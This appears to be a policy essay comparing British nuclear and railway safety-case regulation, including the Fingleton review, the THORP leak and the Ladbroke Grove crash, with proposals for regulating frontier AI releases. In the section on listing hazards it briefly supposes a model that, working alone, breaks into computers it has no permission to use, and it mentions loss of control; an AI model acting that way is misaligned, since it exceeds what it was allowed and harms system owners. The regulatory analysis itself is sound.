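Britain opened its first nuclear power station, Calder Hall in Cumbria, in 1956. By 1965 it had more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025). Nine reactors at four sites still run, and all but one are expected to retire by 2030. Britain has not completed a new reactor since 1995. Going by their opening and closing dates, its licensed power reactors have run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

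Major accidents should be much rarer than one in 1,500 reactor-years, so this record proves less than it seems to. Suppose that every reactor has the same small chance, *r*, of a major accident each year. The probability of getting through *N* reactor-years without one is then about e^(−*rN*). For 1,500 reactor-years this gives:

| True risk per reactor-year | Chance of no major accident in 1,500 reactor-years |
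|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The record makes it unlikely that each reactor's risk of a major accident is above 1 in 500 a year, but at that level nine reactors would still have one about every 55 years. A country whose reactors each had a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would probably have the same clean record as one whose reactors were ten times safer.

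Comparisons with other countries do not help much. The United States, which has traditionally relied on prescriptive rules, had a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but its reactors have together run for about three times as long as Britain's. They are also cooled by water, whereas most British reactors have used gas. The difference between one accident and none is therefore very weak evidence about the two countries' laws. Britain's record is also weak evidence about Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, which will use water.

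Inspections provide some evidence that does not require a disaster. Professional Security's *Nuclear review* reports on a European peer review of fire safety, for which ONR assessed a sample of British sites. It found no fundamental shortfalls across the sector, but recommended that Sellafield, Dounreay and Springfields improve how they organise and prioritise fire safety. This is reassuring about one hazard, although ONR was partly examining the results of its own regulation.

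### The leak that nobody noticed at THORP

The most serious failure at a licensed British plant this century happened at Sellafield, the Cumbrian site that includes Windscale. Its Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 a camera inspection of a sealed cell showed that a pipe had broken and leaked about 83 cubic metres of the solution, which contained around 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium.

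HSE, which licensed nuclear sites at the time, concluded in its 2007 investigation report that the pipe had failed through metal fatigue and that the leak might have begun as early as July 2004. Samples from the cell had shown uranium where there should have been none, and an instrument for detecting escaped liquid had not been working properly. HSE described a plant where staff ignored alarms, did not follow some operating instructions and left safety equipment in poor order for so long that this became normal. The operator had already pleaded guilty to breaching three licence conditions, and a court had fined it £500,000 in October 2006.

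The cell's steel lining held all the liquid, as designed. Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped from the plant. But the people and instruments that should have detected the leak had failed for months. The licence already required proper instructions and working safety equipment, so adding to the safety case would not have helped. Similarly, if an AI developer promised to monitor what its models do, a regulator would learn little from the promise unless it checked that staff responded to the alerts.

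### What the Fingleton review found

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the taskforce in February 2025. John Fingleton, an economist who had run the Office of Fair Trading, led it with four colleagues from the nuclear industry, engineering and law. The taskforce covered civil and military nuclear work but not security, and made 47 recommendations. Ministers summarised its findings in *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (UK Parliament, 2026), saying Britain had a strong safety culture but a system that was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious".

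Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blames regulators, companies, ministers and Parliament. A defence project can answer to as many as six regulators, none of which is in charge. Inspectors and companies put correct procedure ahead of results, and departments are slow to decide policy. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to resist expensive demands.

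| Case in Fingleton's review | What happened | Cost or delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C | The developer designed three systems to protect fish from the cooling-water intakes | £700 million | Environmental and planning law |
| Winfrith, a closed reactor site in Dorset | After four years of asbestos removal, a change of regulator led to the withdrawal of the approved work plan | 12 months and about £8.5 million | Overlap between regulators |
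| Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, fuel handling | Some ONR inspectors pressed for a lifting limit from Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, then accepted the original design | Significant, but no figure | Guidance treated as a rule |
| Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, ventilation | The designer added filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit | Expensive, but no figure | Excessive caution |
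| Atomic Weapons Establishment | The operator argued successfully for less demanding earthquake controls | Saved about £94 million and nine months | The company challenged excessive caution |

The largest sum is for fish protection, which is unrelated to nuclear safety cases. It includes £500 million for intake heads, and modelling by EDF, the developer, suggests that the fish systems together would save 0.083 salmon a year, along with several hundred other fish. Fingleton uses this to criticise environmental law, so an advocate of safety cases could accept every figure and still defend nuclear licensing. The reactor design cases are more relevant. One suggested solution to the lifting problem was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, and Fingleton says that some of the alternatives would have increased the risk.

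These cases show that the problems occur but not how often. Fingleton chose them to illustrate an argument, and his report does not directly cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people could speak openly. He also accepts that regulation is only one reason projects run late. The think tank Policy Exchange, in *Realising the Fingleton Review*, warns that regulatory reform may not produce new power stations without changes to finance, skills and supply chains.

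### How goal-setting law became rigid

The taskforce's criticism is awkward for people who praise goal-setting law for its flexibility. A nuclear company can in principle propose any safe method, but Fingleton describes how companies and inspectors ended up with something close to a rulebook.

Part of the explanation is "relevant good practice", the established methods that inspectors use as a starting point when they judge whether a company has done enough. If the designer of a new reactor goes beyond the usual standard, inspectors may treat its solution as good practice for the next one, so the standard can rise without anyone deciding that the old one was unsafe. Companies follow the guidance closely because they expect that to be the easiest way to get approval, and those that lack experienced staff depend on it most.

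ONR used the same process to set its benchmark for the radiation dose a member of the public receives from a site in normal operation. It starts from an annual risk of death of one in a million, which HSE considers broadly acceptable, and divides it by the assumed 5% increase in the risk of fatal cancer per sievert of radiation. This gives 0.02 millisieverts a year. The legal limit is 1 millisievert, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures.

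ONR meant inspectors to use this benchmark to judge when further questions would waste their time. But ONR calls the figure an "objective" and says it reflects modern standards, so companies design to meet it. When HSE, then the nuclear regulator, revised the guidance in 2006, it lowered dose benchmarks for everyone because companies that did well had brought down the industry's average dose, although estimates of the risk had barely changed.

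The incentives also encourage excessive caution. An inspector can expect blame for an accident but no reward for a power station that opens on time. A company risks delay and a poor reputation if it argues with ONR, but it can often pass the cost of an unnecessary safeguard on to customers or taxpayers. The consultants whom companies hire to write safety cases earn more from complicated ones. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided a cheaper method of modular construction because changing existing designs carried risk and it thought the regulator would not like the method. The regulator said the company had never asked about it.

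Fingleton wants to keep goal-setting law, which he thinks encourages innovation and suits unusual work such as dismantling old plants, but he wants ONR to make its guidance less prescriptive. The taskforce's interim report had already praised the law's adaptability, which ONR (2025) welcomed. Overlapping regulators caused the delay at Winfrith, and prescriptive environmental law led to much of the spending on fish. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved £94 million without any change in the law, which suggests that companies could have used the freedom they already had more often.

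The law is still partly to blame. If it requires only that a company do what is reasonably practicable, somebody has to decide when the company has done enough. Fingleton complains that inspectors will say a proposal is "not good enough" without saying what would be. Under a prescriptive rule, the company at least knows when it has complied. He considered a fixed level below which a risk would automatically count as low enough, but preferred a direction from ministers under which very low risks would normally count as low enough. Either would give companies some of the certainty of a rule.

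The dose benchmarks that Fingleton criticises appear in ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, the published guidance that Clymer and colleagues present as a model for AI regulators. An AI regulator could still publish similar guidance, but it would need to separate the minimum standard from examples of good practice and explain any increase in the minimum. Otherwise the most cautious developer's tests could become compulsory for every model, whether or not they produced useful information.

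### The government's response and its progress

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle within days of publication. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March, set out how it would carry them out by the end of 2027, as long as Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. Starmer wrote in the foreword that "This is not deregulation." The main changes are:

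- a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators, with ONR as lead regulator on projects that involve several of them until the commission exists;
- a merger of ONR with the separate regulator for military nuclear safety;
- shorter safety cases that operators write for their own use;
- an expert panel on acceptable risk, followed by new official guidance on ALARP;
- a legal objective for ONR to support economic growth, climate policy and national security.

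The government did not follow Fingleton in every detail. He wanted ministers to define acceptable risk and issue directions to the regulators. The government instead asked the panel to advise, left the regulators to apply its advice as appropriate, and kept the legal dose limits. Fingleton also wanted to let developers pay into a nature fund instead of carrying out detailed habitat assessments, but the government promised such an alternative only for defence projects that need it for national security.

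The new objective for ONR moves away from a lesson of Piper Alpha, after which Britain took offshore safety from a department that was also concerned with oil production. ONR will remain a separate safety regulator, but its inspectors may find it harder to delay a power station when they have a legal duty to value its contribution to growth. The government argues that ONR cannot currently take account of the wider benefits of nuclear power. ONR could weigh those benefits without weakening safety, but only if Parliament made clear which duty comes first.

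By September 2026 ONR had brought the regulators together in a lead regulator group and published revised guidance on safety cases, according to World Nuclear News. An independent panel had also begun to oversee the reforms, as ONR reported in *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). But the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged that significant progress had been made on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and that some clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Wangmo also reported a new ONR policy stating that the law does not prescribe relevant good practice.

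In November the heads of nuclear companies and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply on changing the industry's culture, according to *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call for sector-wide* (nuclear-news, 2026). Fingleton had complained that companies and regulators did not challenge each other enough. Closer cooperation may speed up decisions, but it will not necessarily lead them to challenge each other more.

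### The critics, and the case for caution

The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which advises the government, welcomed the review but had several reservations. In *Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2026), it warns that some lessons from nuclear commissions abroad are negative, and that reform must not leave the operation of existing plants short of resources. It also doubts that waste disposal needs a single regulator, because ONR and the Environment Agency already work together effectively. And it thinks Fingleton should have paid more attention to the waste that new reactors will leave for later generations. Faster approval can move costs into the future, and a comparison of construction budgets will not include them.

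Environmental groups were much harsher. *GOING NUCLEAR* (2026), an article by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, collects their objections. The professional body for ecologists said the taskforce had no environmental expertise and had relied on selective or extreme examples, many from outside the nuclear industry. The Wildlife Trusts accused Fingleton of blaming nature protection at Hinkley Point C without examining the developer's own decisions. Sam Dumitriu of the campaign group Britain Remade, however, defended the review's examples in detail. The article concludes that Fingleton's team was probably overambitious and may have listened too much to nuclear interests, but that many of its other proposals are worth keeping. These objections weaken the review's case about fish and habitats much more than its case about ONR's guidance.

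Defenders of the present system can also reply that the safety record required caution. THORP gives them some support, since a precaution that might have looked excessive the day before the pipe broke kept the liquid inside the plant. Many safeguards that were never needed look wasteful in hindsight, but regulators have to decide without knowing which ones will be needed.

But THORP shows that a plant with a cautious safety case can still be run carelessly. Fingleton argues that long safety cases make this worse because the people who should use them cannot find what matters. He estimates that one Hinkley Point C reactor could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Delays caused by excessive caution therefore also harm people, but a nuclear inspector is not allowed to consider that harm in an individual decision. The accident record would probably look the same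 if Britain had been somewhat less careful, so it cannot settle whether Britain has been too cautious.

An AI regulator might face the opposite problem, with companies doing too little. Nuclear companies can often afford to do too much because they have few competitors and somebody else pays. AI developers compete to release new models and can lose customers by waiting, so they have more reason to argue that they have already done enough. The same vague duty that led nuclear companies to add unnecessary filters could leave an AI company with too few safeguards, unless a regulator was willing to tell it to stop.

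## Why did Britain's railways adopt safety cases and then drop them?

Britain required railway safety cases from 28 February 1994 until autumn 2006. Ministers introduced them because they were about to split the state railway among many companies, and withdrew them because a European directive called for a different system. Neither reason had much to do with whether safety cases prevented accidents.

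### Dividing British Rail

British Rail had run the track, the signals and the trains, so one management could decide how they worked together. From April 1994 a new company, Railtrack, ran the track and signals, while separate operators ran the trains. If an operator changed how it trained its drivers, Railtrack needed to know whether its signals still gave enough protection.

The government responded with *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, which took effect about a month before Railtrack started work. Ministers adopted the Health and Safety Commission's proposals unchanged. The regulations also implemented parts of a 1991 European directive on access to railway infrastructure. Their explanatory note does not mention any accident.

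The advocates' accounts, which trace safety cases to accidents, therefore fit the railways poorly. The King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash may have made officials more receptive to the idea, but the regulations came more than five years after Clapham. The immediate problem was how to let many separate companies share one network safely.

### Railtrack as judge of its customers

Under the 1994 regulations, HSE had to accept Railtrack's safety case before anyone could use the network, and Railtrack then had to accept each train operator's case at least 28 days before the operator's trains ran. A company that ran its own trains on track it controlled needed only HSE's acceptance. Companies already running in February 1994 had two years to comply. An operator that Railtrack refused could appeal to the Secretary of State.

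HSE and Railtrack applied different tests. To accept a safety case, HSE had to be satisfied "with the case for health and safety made out in it". Railtrack looked only at the operator's procedures that might affect its own legal duties, and asked whether those procedures, combined with everyone else's procedures, would let it meet those duties. Apart from some specific information about stations, the operator had to supply only the detail Railtrack needed for this. HSE received a copy of each case that Railtrack accepted, and could still inspect the operator and enforce the 1974 Act, but nobody had to decide whether a train operator's safety case was convincing as a whole.

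Railtrack also earned its income by charging these operators to use its track, so refusing a safety case could cost it money. A similar chain of approval for AI might let a developer accept safety cases from businesses that build products on its model. The developer would know the model best, as Railtrack knew its network, but it would be judging its own customers and might consider only its own liability.

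Railway safety cases also differed from what AI researchers now mean by the term. The 1994 regulations defined a safety case as a document containing required particulars, most of which concerned management, such as the company's safety policy, staff competence, audits and the passing of information to other companies. The company had to demonstrate that its management system was adequate, so the document did contain some argument. But the company had to state only the "significant findings" of its risk assessment, which was much less than the offshore regulations required.

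### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The train had one system that warned the driver about signals and another that could apply the brakes automatically, but neither was working.

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service left Paddington station in London, passed signal SN109 at red and hit a high-speed train almost head-on at Ladbroke Grove, at a combined speed of about 210 km/h. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. According to Railway Gazette, a trade magazine, the root cause appeared to be an unsafe layout of track and signals that British Rail introduced between 1989 and 1992. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, also criticised the training of the Thames Trains driver, whom the company had hired that February.

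The driver's mistake was the ninth of its kind at SN109 in just over five years, according to Thompsons, a law firm that represents trade unions. The Independent reported that Cullen found a "lamentable failure" by Railtrack to act on recommendations from incidents at Royal Oak in 1995 and at SN109 in February 1998. Thames Trains had not fully carried out the Royal Oak recommendations either. Cullen thought properly trained signallers might have sent an emergency message in time to stop the Thames train.

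These failures concerned matters that the safety cases had to cover. Each company had to show that it had adequate arrangements for investigating incidents and for joining other companies' investigations. The requirements did not specifically mention carrying out the resulting recommendations, though the broader duty to have an adequate management system arguably covered this. A reviewer who read only the safety case would have seen a sound procedure for holding inquiries. To find the failure, the reviewer would have had to check what Railtrack did after each inquiry.

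The regulations gave HSE little help with such checks, because companies had to keep their audit reports and a record of any action they took but did not have to send either to HSE. An AI regulator could avoid this weakness by requiring developers to report each recommendation from an incident review and the date they acted on it.

### HSE takes over in 2000

John Prescott, the minister responsible for transport, signed *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* three days before the first anniversary of Ladbroke Grove. They came into force on 31 December, and Buhl and colleagues cite this version. The explanatory note gives no reasons for the changes, but most of them reduced reliance on Railtrack's judgement.

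Every train and station operator now needed HSE to accept its safety case. Railtrack still scrutinised each one but could only recommend a decision, and HSE had to give reasons if it disagreed. Railtrack also had to get an independent body to assess its own case and each operator's. An independent body had to audit Railtrack and the operators at least once a year and report the results, with a copy to HSE. Railtrack had seven days to tell HSE if it knew that an operator was departing from its safety case in a way likely to increase the risk of serious injury.

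The public could now inspect accepted safety cases, except for commercially confidential or security-sensitive information. This went further than the offshore regime and would let outsiders check whether a company followed its stated procedures.

Two weaknesses remained. Railtrack chose the independent assessors, who by law had only to be competent and independent enough to be objective. The change was also slow, because HSE treated every current safety case as already accepted. Train operators had up to two years to submit a revised one, depending on when their next review was due, so some could run until the end of 2002 on a case that only Railtrack had accepted.

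Faulty track caused two further accidents. On 17 October 2000, before the new regulations took effect, a cracked rail broke up under a fast train at Hatfield in Hertfordshire, killing four people. On 10 May 2002, a train derailed at Potters Bar, a few miles away, because a set of points (the moving rails that guide trains from one track to another) was in poor condition, and seven people died.

Contractors maintained the track in both places, and Railtrack's safety case had to explain how it managed their work. HSE had been responsible for accepting that safety case since 1994, so the two accidents suggest that moving acceptance from a company to a regulator could not solve the whole problem. HSE could judge the arrangements Railtrack described, but its acceptance did not ensure that anyone would find and replace the cracked rail.

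### What Cullen recommended

On 20 September 2001, Cullen published the second part of his Ladbroke Grove report, which covered how the industry managed and regulated safety. It proposed major changes, and ministers immediately accepted all 74 recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, about two weeks later.

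Cullen had recommended safety cases for the offshore industry 11 years earlier, and he did not propose abolishing them on the railways. The government kept the 2000 regulations for another five years after accepting his report. Thompsons considered the report's chapter on the management and culture of safety the most important. That fits what had gone wrong at SN109, where Railtrack and Thames Trains had failed to carry out recommendations that addressed the danger.

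Officials then had to keep the new recommendations from meeting the same fate. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates railway safety, later asked Pam Warren, a Ladbroke Grove survivor, to examine progress on about 200 recommendations from the inquiries into the two crashes. Warren thought companies and public bodies had fully completed 179. ORR replied that the Health and Safety Commission had closed all but two between 2002 and 2005. The counts probably differ because an official can close a recommendation once someone has dealt with it reasonably, while Warren wanted consistent and comprehensive results.

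### Certificates instead of safety cases

*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) replaced the safety case regime. After 30 September 2006, a company could run trains on the main line only if it maintained a safety management system that met the regulations and held a current safety certificate. The company in charge of the infrastructure needed a similar document, called a safety authorisation. ORR took over railway safety from HSE that year and became responsible for issuing both documents.

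According to an official explanation published by ORR, Britain dropped railway safety cases partly because it had to implement the European Railway Safety Directive, which aimed to make safety approval more consistent across the EU. Ministers also wanted to combine several sets of regulations that covered different parts of the industry. Officials regarded the directive's requirement for a management system as similar to the old requirement for a safety case, so they were not rejecting the earlier approach as a failure.

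The table shows how control over train operators changed.

| | 1994 | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Railtrack, for operators using its track | HSE, after a recommendation from Railtrack | ORR |
| What the operator submits | Safety case | Safety case | Evidence of its safety management system |
| Main question | Would the operator's procedures let Railtrack meet its own duties? | Is the case for health and safety satisfactory? | Does the management system meet the legal requirements? |
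| Audits | The operator arranges its own | An independent body audits it at least once a year | The operator arranges its own and sends ORR a yearly safety report |

An operator must still show how it assesses and controls risks, keeps staff competent, works with other companies and learns from incidents. The duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable still applies because it comes from the 1974 Act. Companies use a common European method to judge significant changes to the railway. The old safety cases mostly described management, so the practical change was smaller than the new name suggests.

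Control became lighter in other areas. Tramways and heritage railways need a safety management system but no certificate. ROGS also replaced a separate requirement for official approval of new works and equipment with checks that the company itself arranges with a competent person.

Britain has not returned to railway safety cases since leaving the EU. A version of ROGS that ORR (2021) prepared as a guide for users shows that ministers amended the regulations to work outside the EU. This is only weak evidence that they preferred certificates, because amending existing law was much easier than designing a new regime.

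The change also matters for current AI proposals, because a railway safety management system, like an AI company's safety framework, covers the whole company. Buhl and colleagues want developers to add a safety case for each model, which would take AI in the opposite direction from the railways. A good argument for this is that a train operator runs much the same service for years, while a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked. The argument depends on that difference and gets no support from the railways' experience.

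### Did train accidents become less common?

Andrew Evans, a transport safety statistician, compared the railways' safety record after the break-up of British Rail with the earlier trend. He found no evidence that safety had become worse, and the record was at least as good as the trend would have predicted. Many people had concluded that the break-up made trains more dangerous, after accidents at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar killed 49 people in less than five years.

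This result provides little evidence about the effect of safety cases alone. Accidents were already becoming less common before 1994, and the new rules arrived together with the break-up, so Evans's comparison measures their combined effect. Dividing the railway may have increased the risk while safety cases reduced it, or neither may have had much effect.

The years after 2006 are also hard to interpret. A derailment at Grayrigg in Cumbria killed one passenger in February 2007. No other passenger died in a collision or derailment on the main line until August 2020, when a train hit debris from a drain near Stonehaven in Scotland and three people died. The railway's longest period without such a passenger death therefore came after it had dropped safety cases. This weakens the claim that safety cases were essential, but it does not show that certificates worked better, because equipment had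 also improved.

The clearest example is the train protection and warning system (TPWS), which uses trackside equipment to brake a train automatically if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It could not always stop the fastest trains in time. The joint inquiry by Cullen and John Uff, who had investigated Southall, found weaknesses in the system but said that companies should continue installing it, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*. Companies finished installing it around the end of 2003, almost three years before safety cases ended.

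TPWS addressed the kind of mistake that led to Southall and Ladbroke Grove. It could not have prevented Hatfield or Potters Bar, where the track failed, so better inspection and maintenance must also have contributed to the later safety record. Railways also withdrew older carriages that gave passengers less protection in a crash.

The Railway Safety Regulations 1999, a prescriptive rule with a deadline, required train protection. Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit its trains with the more advanced automatic train protection, and the safety case rules had not made it do so. Like the government's requirement for shutdown valves after Piper Alpha, the regulations put a specific safeguard on every train without waiting for each company to argue whether it was worth the cost. This approach works only when officials know which safeguard they want, as they did for trains passing red signals.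 They know this for few of the severe risks from frontier AI.

Researchers might still learn something from how the rules were phased in. Companies gained acceptance of their safety cases on different dates between 1994 and 1996, and moved to HSE's direct control on different dates after 2000. Drivers passed red signals hundreds of times a year, which may be enough to compare each company's record before and after its own change. This comparison would help separate the effects of the safety case rules from those of other improvements that spread across the whole network in the same years.

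## Could the railways' three tests for accepting risk be applied to AI models?

A British railway company making an important change, such as new signalling, must follow a set method to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each hazard (a condition that could lead to an accident), it uses one of three tests: an established code of practice, a comparison with a similar system already in use, or an explicit estimate of the risk. AI developers already use rough versions of all three tests to justify releasing a model, but the railway method adds conditions that each test must meet.

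### Where the method comes from

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out this "common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment". It replaced a 2009 version and was partly meant to help open the railway market to competition, which was harder when EU countries had different ways of showing that railway systems were safe. Under a common method, one country could accept an assessment done in another.

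Britain kept the method when it left the EU. *The Rail Safety (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* adapted the text, for example by replacing "a Member State" with "Great Britain", and ORR's *European railway safety legislation* confirms that the method still applies. It covers the main line but not metros or heritage railways that run on their own tracks. An updated regulation is expected, according to an April 2026 note in *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) from RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, but the note does not specify whether it will be British or European.

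ORR reviewed the railway safety regulations and their supporting methods in 2025, and its *Impact of ROGS* reports that they were working well. This is weak evidence that the method prevents accidents, because ORR runs the system itself and relied largely on consulting the industry.

ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) promises guidance by the end of 2026 on how the method applies to AI used on the railways, but adds that "Our role is not to regulate AI itself". The method would be much harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no single job or known setting, than to a program that looks for cracked rails.

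### Describing the system

Suppose a developer has sold access to Model 4 for ten months through a chat service and an interface that other companies build on. It now wants to release Model 5, which is better at programming and biology and can work alone for up to a day, using a web browser and other software.

The company making the change, which the regulation calls the "proposer", starts by describing the system's purpose, functions, boundaries, connections to other systems, surroundings and existing safeguards, and the assumptions behind the assessment. According to ORR's guide for companies, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2023), the description must also cover how the system operates when something has gone wrong. For Model 5, the developer would have to state which tools the model can use, how long it can run, who can buy access, and what happens if the monitoring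 system fails.

Buhl and colleagues' objection that nobody can work through every use of a general-purpose model applies here. The railways have a partial answer, because a manufacturer can assess a new train before it knows every route, and the operator that buys it then assesses its use on particular lines. Similarly, a bank that connected Model 5 to its payment system could assess that connection. Individual chat users could not assess their own uses, so the developer would remain responsible for assessing those risks.

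### Deciding whether the change is significant

If a change could affect safety, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. The regulation gives six criteria:

- how bad the worst credible failure would be;
- how new the change is to the industry or the company;
- how complex it is;
- whether the company would be unable to monitor it and step in;
- whether the company would be unable to reverse it;
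- whether it adds to other recent changes that were not significant on their own.

The regulation sets no thresholds. ORR suggests that a company first consider recent changes together, then weigh the uncertainty against the worst consequence, and turn to monitoring and reversibility if the answer is still unclear. A company may not split a significant change into small pieces to avoid the full method.

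Model 5 would count as significant because working alone for a day is new and a failure could be severe. Publishing the weights of even a modest model would probably count too, since the developer could not monitor or withdraw every copy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar rule about accumulated changes. It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed or had accumulated six months' worth of improvements from further training and similar methods. This was a firmer trigger than the railway criteria provide.

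The railway method has a serious weakness at this stage. The proposer decides whether a change is minor, and the independent assessor who later checks its work cannot question that decision, although ORR can examine the records. A railway company that decides a change is minor still has to assess the risk under other safety law. An AI developer might face no such duty and could avoid the whole process by calling a release minor. An AI version should therefore require someone outside the company to agree with that judgement.

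### Listing the hazards

For a significant change, a competent team must identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard. It can then set aside "broadly acceptable" ones, where the risk is so small that no further safeguard would be reasonable. The proposer must justify setting aside each hazard, and their combined risk must stay below a defined share of the total. ORR gives a paper cut and a meteorite strike as examples, and expects companies to set aside few hazards.

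Model 5's developer could reasonably set aside the chance that the model gives someone the wrong time for a film. The meteorite example is harder to apply, because the developer might argue that losing control of the model is just as unlikely. Scientists have evidence about how often meteorites hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for AI models. A developer should therefore set aside only hazards whose worst consequences are small.

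Suppose that four hazards remain for the developer to judge:

1. Thieves steal the model's weights.
2. Criminals use the chat service to write fraudulent messages.
3. The model, working alone, breaks into computers that it has no permission to use.
4. Someone with little training uses the model's help to make a biological weapon.

The developer can choose a different test for each hazard or combine tests, and the assessor cannot impose one. But each test has conditions that limit when the developer can use it.

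### Could the EU code serve as a code of practice?

A railway code of practice must be widely recognised in the industry, or the company must justify it to the assessor. It must also be relevant to the hazard and available to assessors. If a code meets these conditions and covers the hazard, the company can treat the risk as acceptable without further analysis. A company that departs from the code must show that its alternative is at least as safe.

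The nearest equivalent for AI is the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code is therefore widely but not universally recognised.

The EU code's relevance to particular hazards is more doubtful. The railway regulation defines a code as written rules that control specific hazards when a company applies them correctly. A railway standard might set a train's maximum stopping distance, for example. Most of the EU code's safety chapter instead describes a process in which the company identifies severe risks, decides what level it will accept, tests the model and adds safeguards. A developer could follow every step and still misjudge how much Model 5 helps someone make a weapon, so citing the code would show only that the developer had assessed that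 hazard.

The code is more useful against theft. It calls for the company to state which attackers its security should stop, and lists measures for protecting the weights. The company could also use older computer security standards, since the railway method allows codes from other industries if the assessor accepts them and the company shows that they work in the new setting. Model 5's developer could probably use the code and these standards to justify its protection against ordinary criminals, but it would need a separate argument for protection against a foreign intelligence service.

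The code may improve over time, but only if people record what happens to the companies that follow it. Under the regulation, a code is relevant if it has successfully controlled similar hazards before. AI codes do not yet have such a record, and a year or two without a catastrophe would do little to establish one.

### Could the previous model serve as a reference system?

For the second test, the company compares the change with a reference system that meets four conditions:

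- use has already shown that its level of safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today;
- it has similar functions and connections;
- it works under similar operating conditions;
- it works in a similar environment.

If the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that it is at least as safe.

Model 4 seems a natural reference for fraud through the chat service, because both models write text for the same users behind the same filters and the developer has ten months of abuse reports. The comparison holds only for the chat service without the web browser, since the browser lets the model send messages itself, which is a new function. It also fails for unauthorised break-ins, because Model 4 could not work alone for a day.

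Even for fraud, the developer would struggle to show that Model 4 was acceptably safe. ORR expects a company to monitor how often the reference system fails unsafely and to check that the rate is no worse than the company predicted. A developer can count only the fraudsters it catches, so a low count could mean that it is missing many. The condition about approval is also hard to meet where no regulator has ever approved a model.

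If each model is compared only with the last, risk can grow unnoticed. Suppose the developer's tests cannot detect an increase in risk of 10% or less. Each new model could then be 10% riskier than the last and still appear equally safe. After 12 releases, the risk would be about 3.1 times the original level (1.1¹²), although every model had passed its comparison. Total harm could also rise without any change in the models, because more people used them. A developer could limit the growth in risk from model to model by comparing every release with one fixed baseline and justifying that baseline through one of the other tests.

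The EU code has its own reference test, which reduces the testing required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". A model can qualify as a reference if it has completed the code's full risk assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the code's safety chapter appeared, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The railway method is stricter on this point, because it requires positive evidence that the reference system is safe.

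### Comparison with other companies' models

Some developers compare their models with what is already available elsewhere to judge marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the marginal risk of models with published weights against existing technology, such as web search. It found that most earlier studies of misuse had not shown how much risk the models added.

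Companies have put versions of this idea into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for something similar. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

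Marginal risk is the right measure of how much harm a company would prevent by holding back a release. If anyone can already find the same instructions online, refusing to provide them achieves little. But if the existing risk is unacceptable, the total remains unacceptable however little the release adds. Under the railway method, a rival's unsafe model could not serve as a reference, and the rival's failure to add safeguards would be a reason to distrust the comparison. If developers each justified a release by pointing to the others, they could all release dangerous models without anyone showing that the overall risk was acceptable.

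### Can developers estimate the risk explicitly?

The third test is an explicit estimate of how often harm will occur and how severe it will be, in numbers or words. It covers hazards that the other tests do not. In Britain the company must then reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The method must reflect the system correctly, and minor changes in the inputs must not lead to significantly different safety requirements.

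For the biological weapon hazard, the developer could use a simple risk model:

expected deaths a year = *N* × *f* × *u* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of people who seriously try to use the model for this purpose each year, and *f* is the chance each of them has of getting past the safeguards. The model's help raises the chance of a successful attack by *u*, and such an attack kills *D* people. With invented values of *N* = 10, *f* = 10%, *u* = 0.1 percentage points and *D* = 10,000, the result is 10 expected deaths a year.

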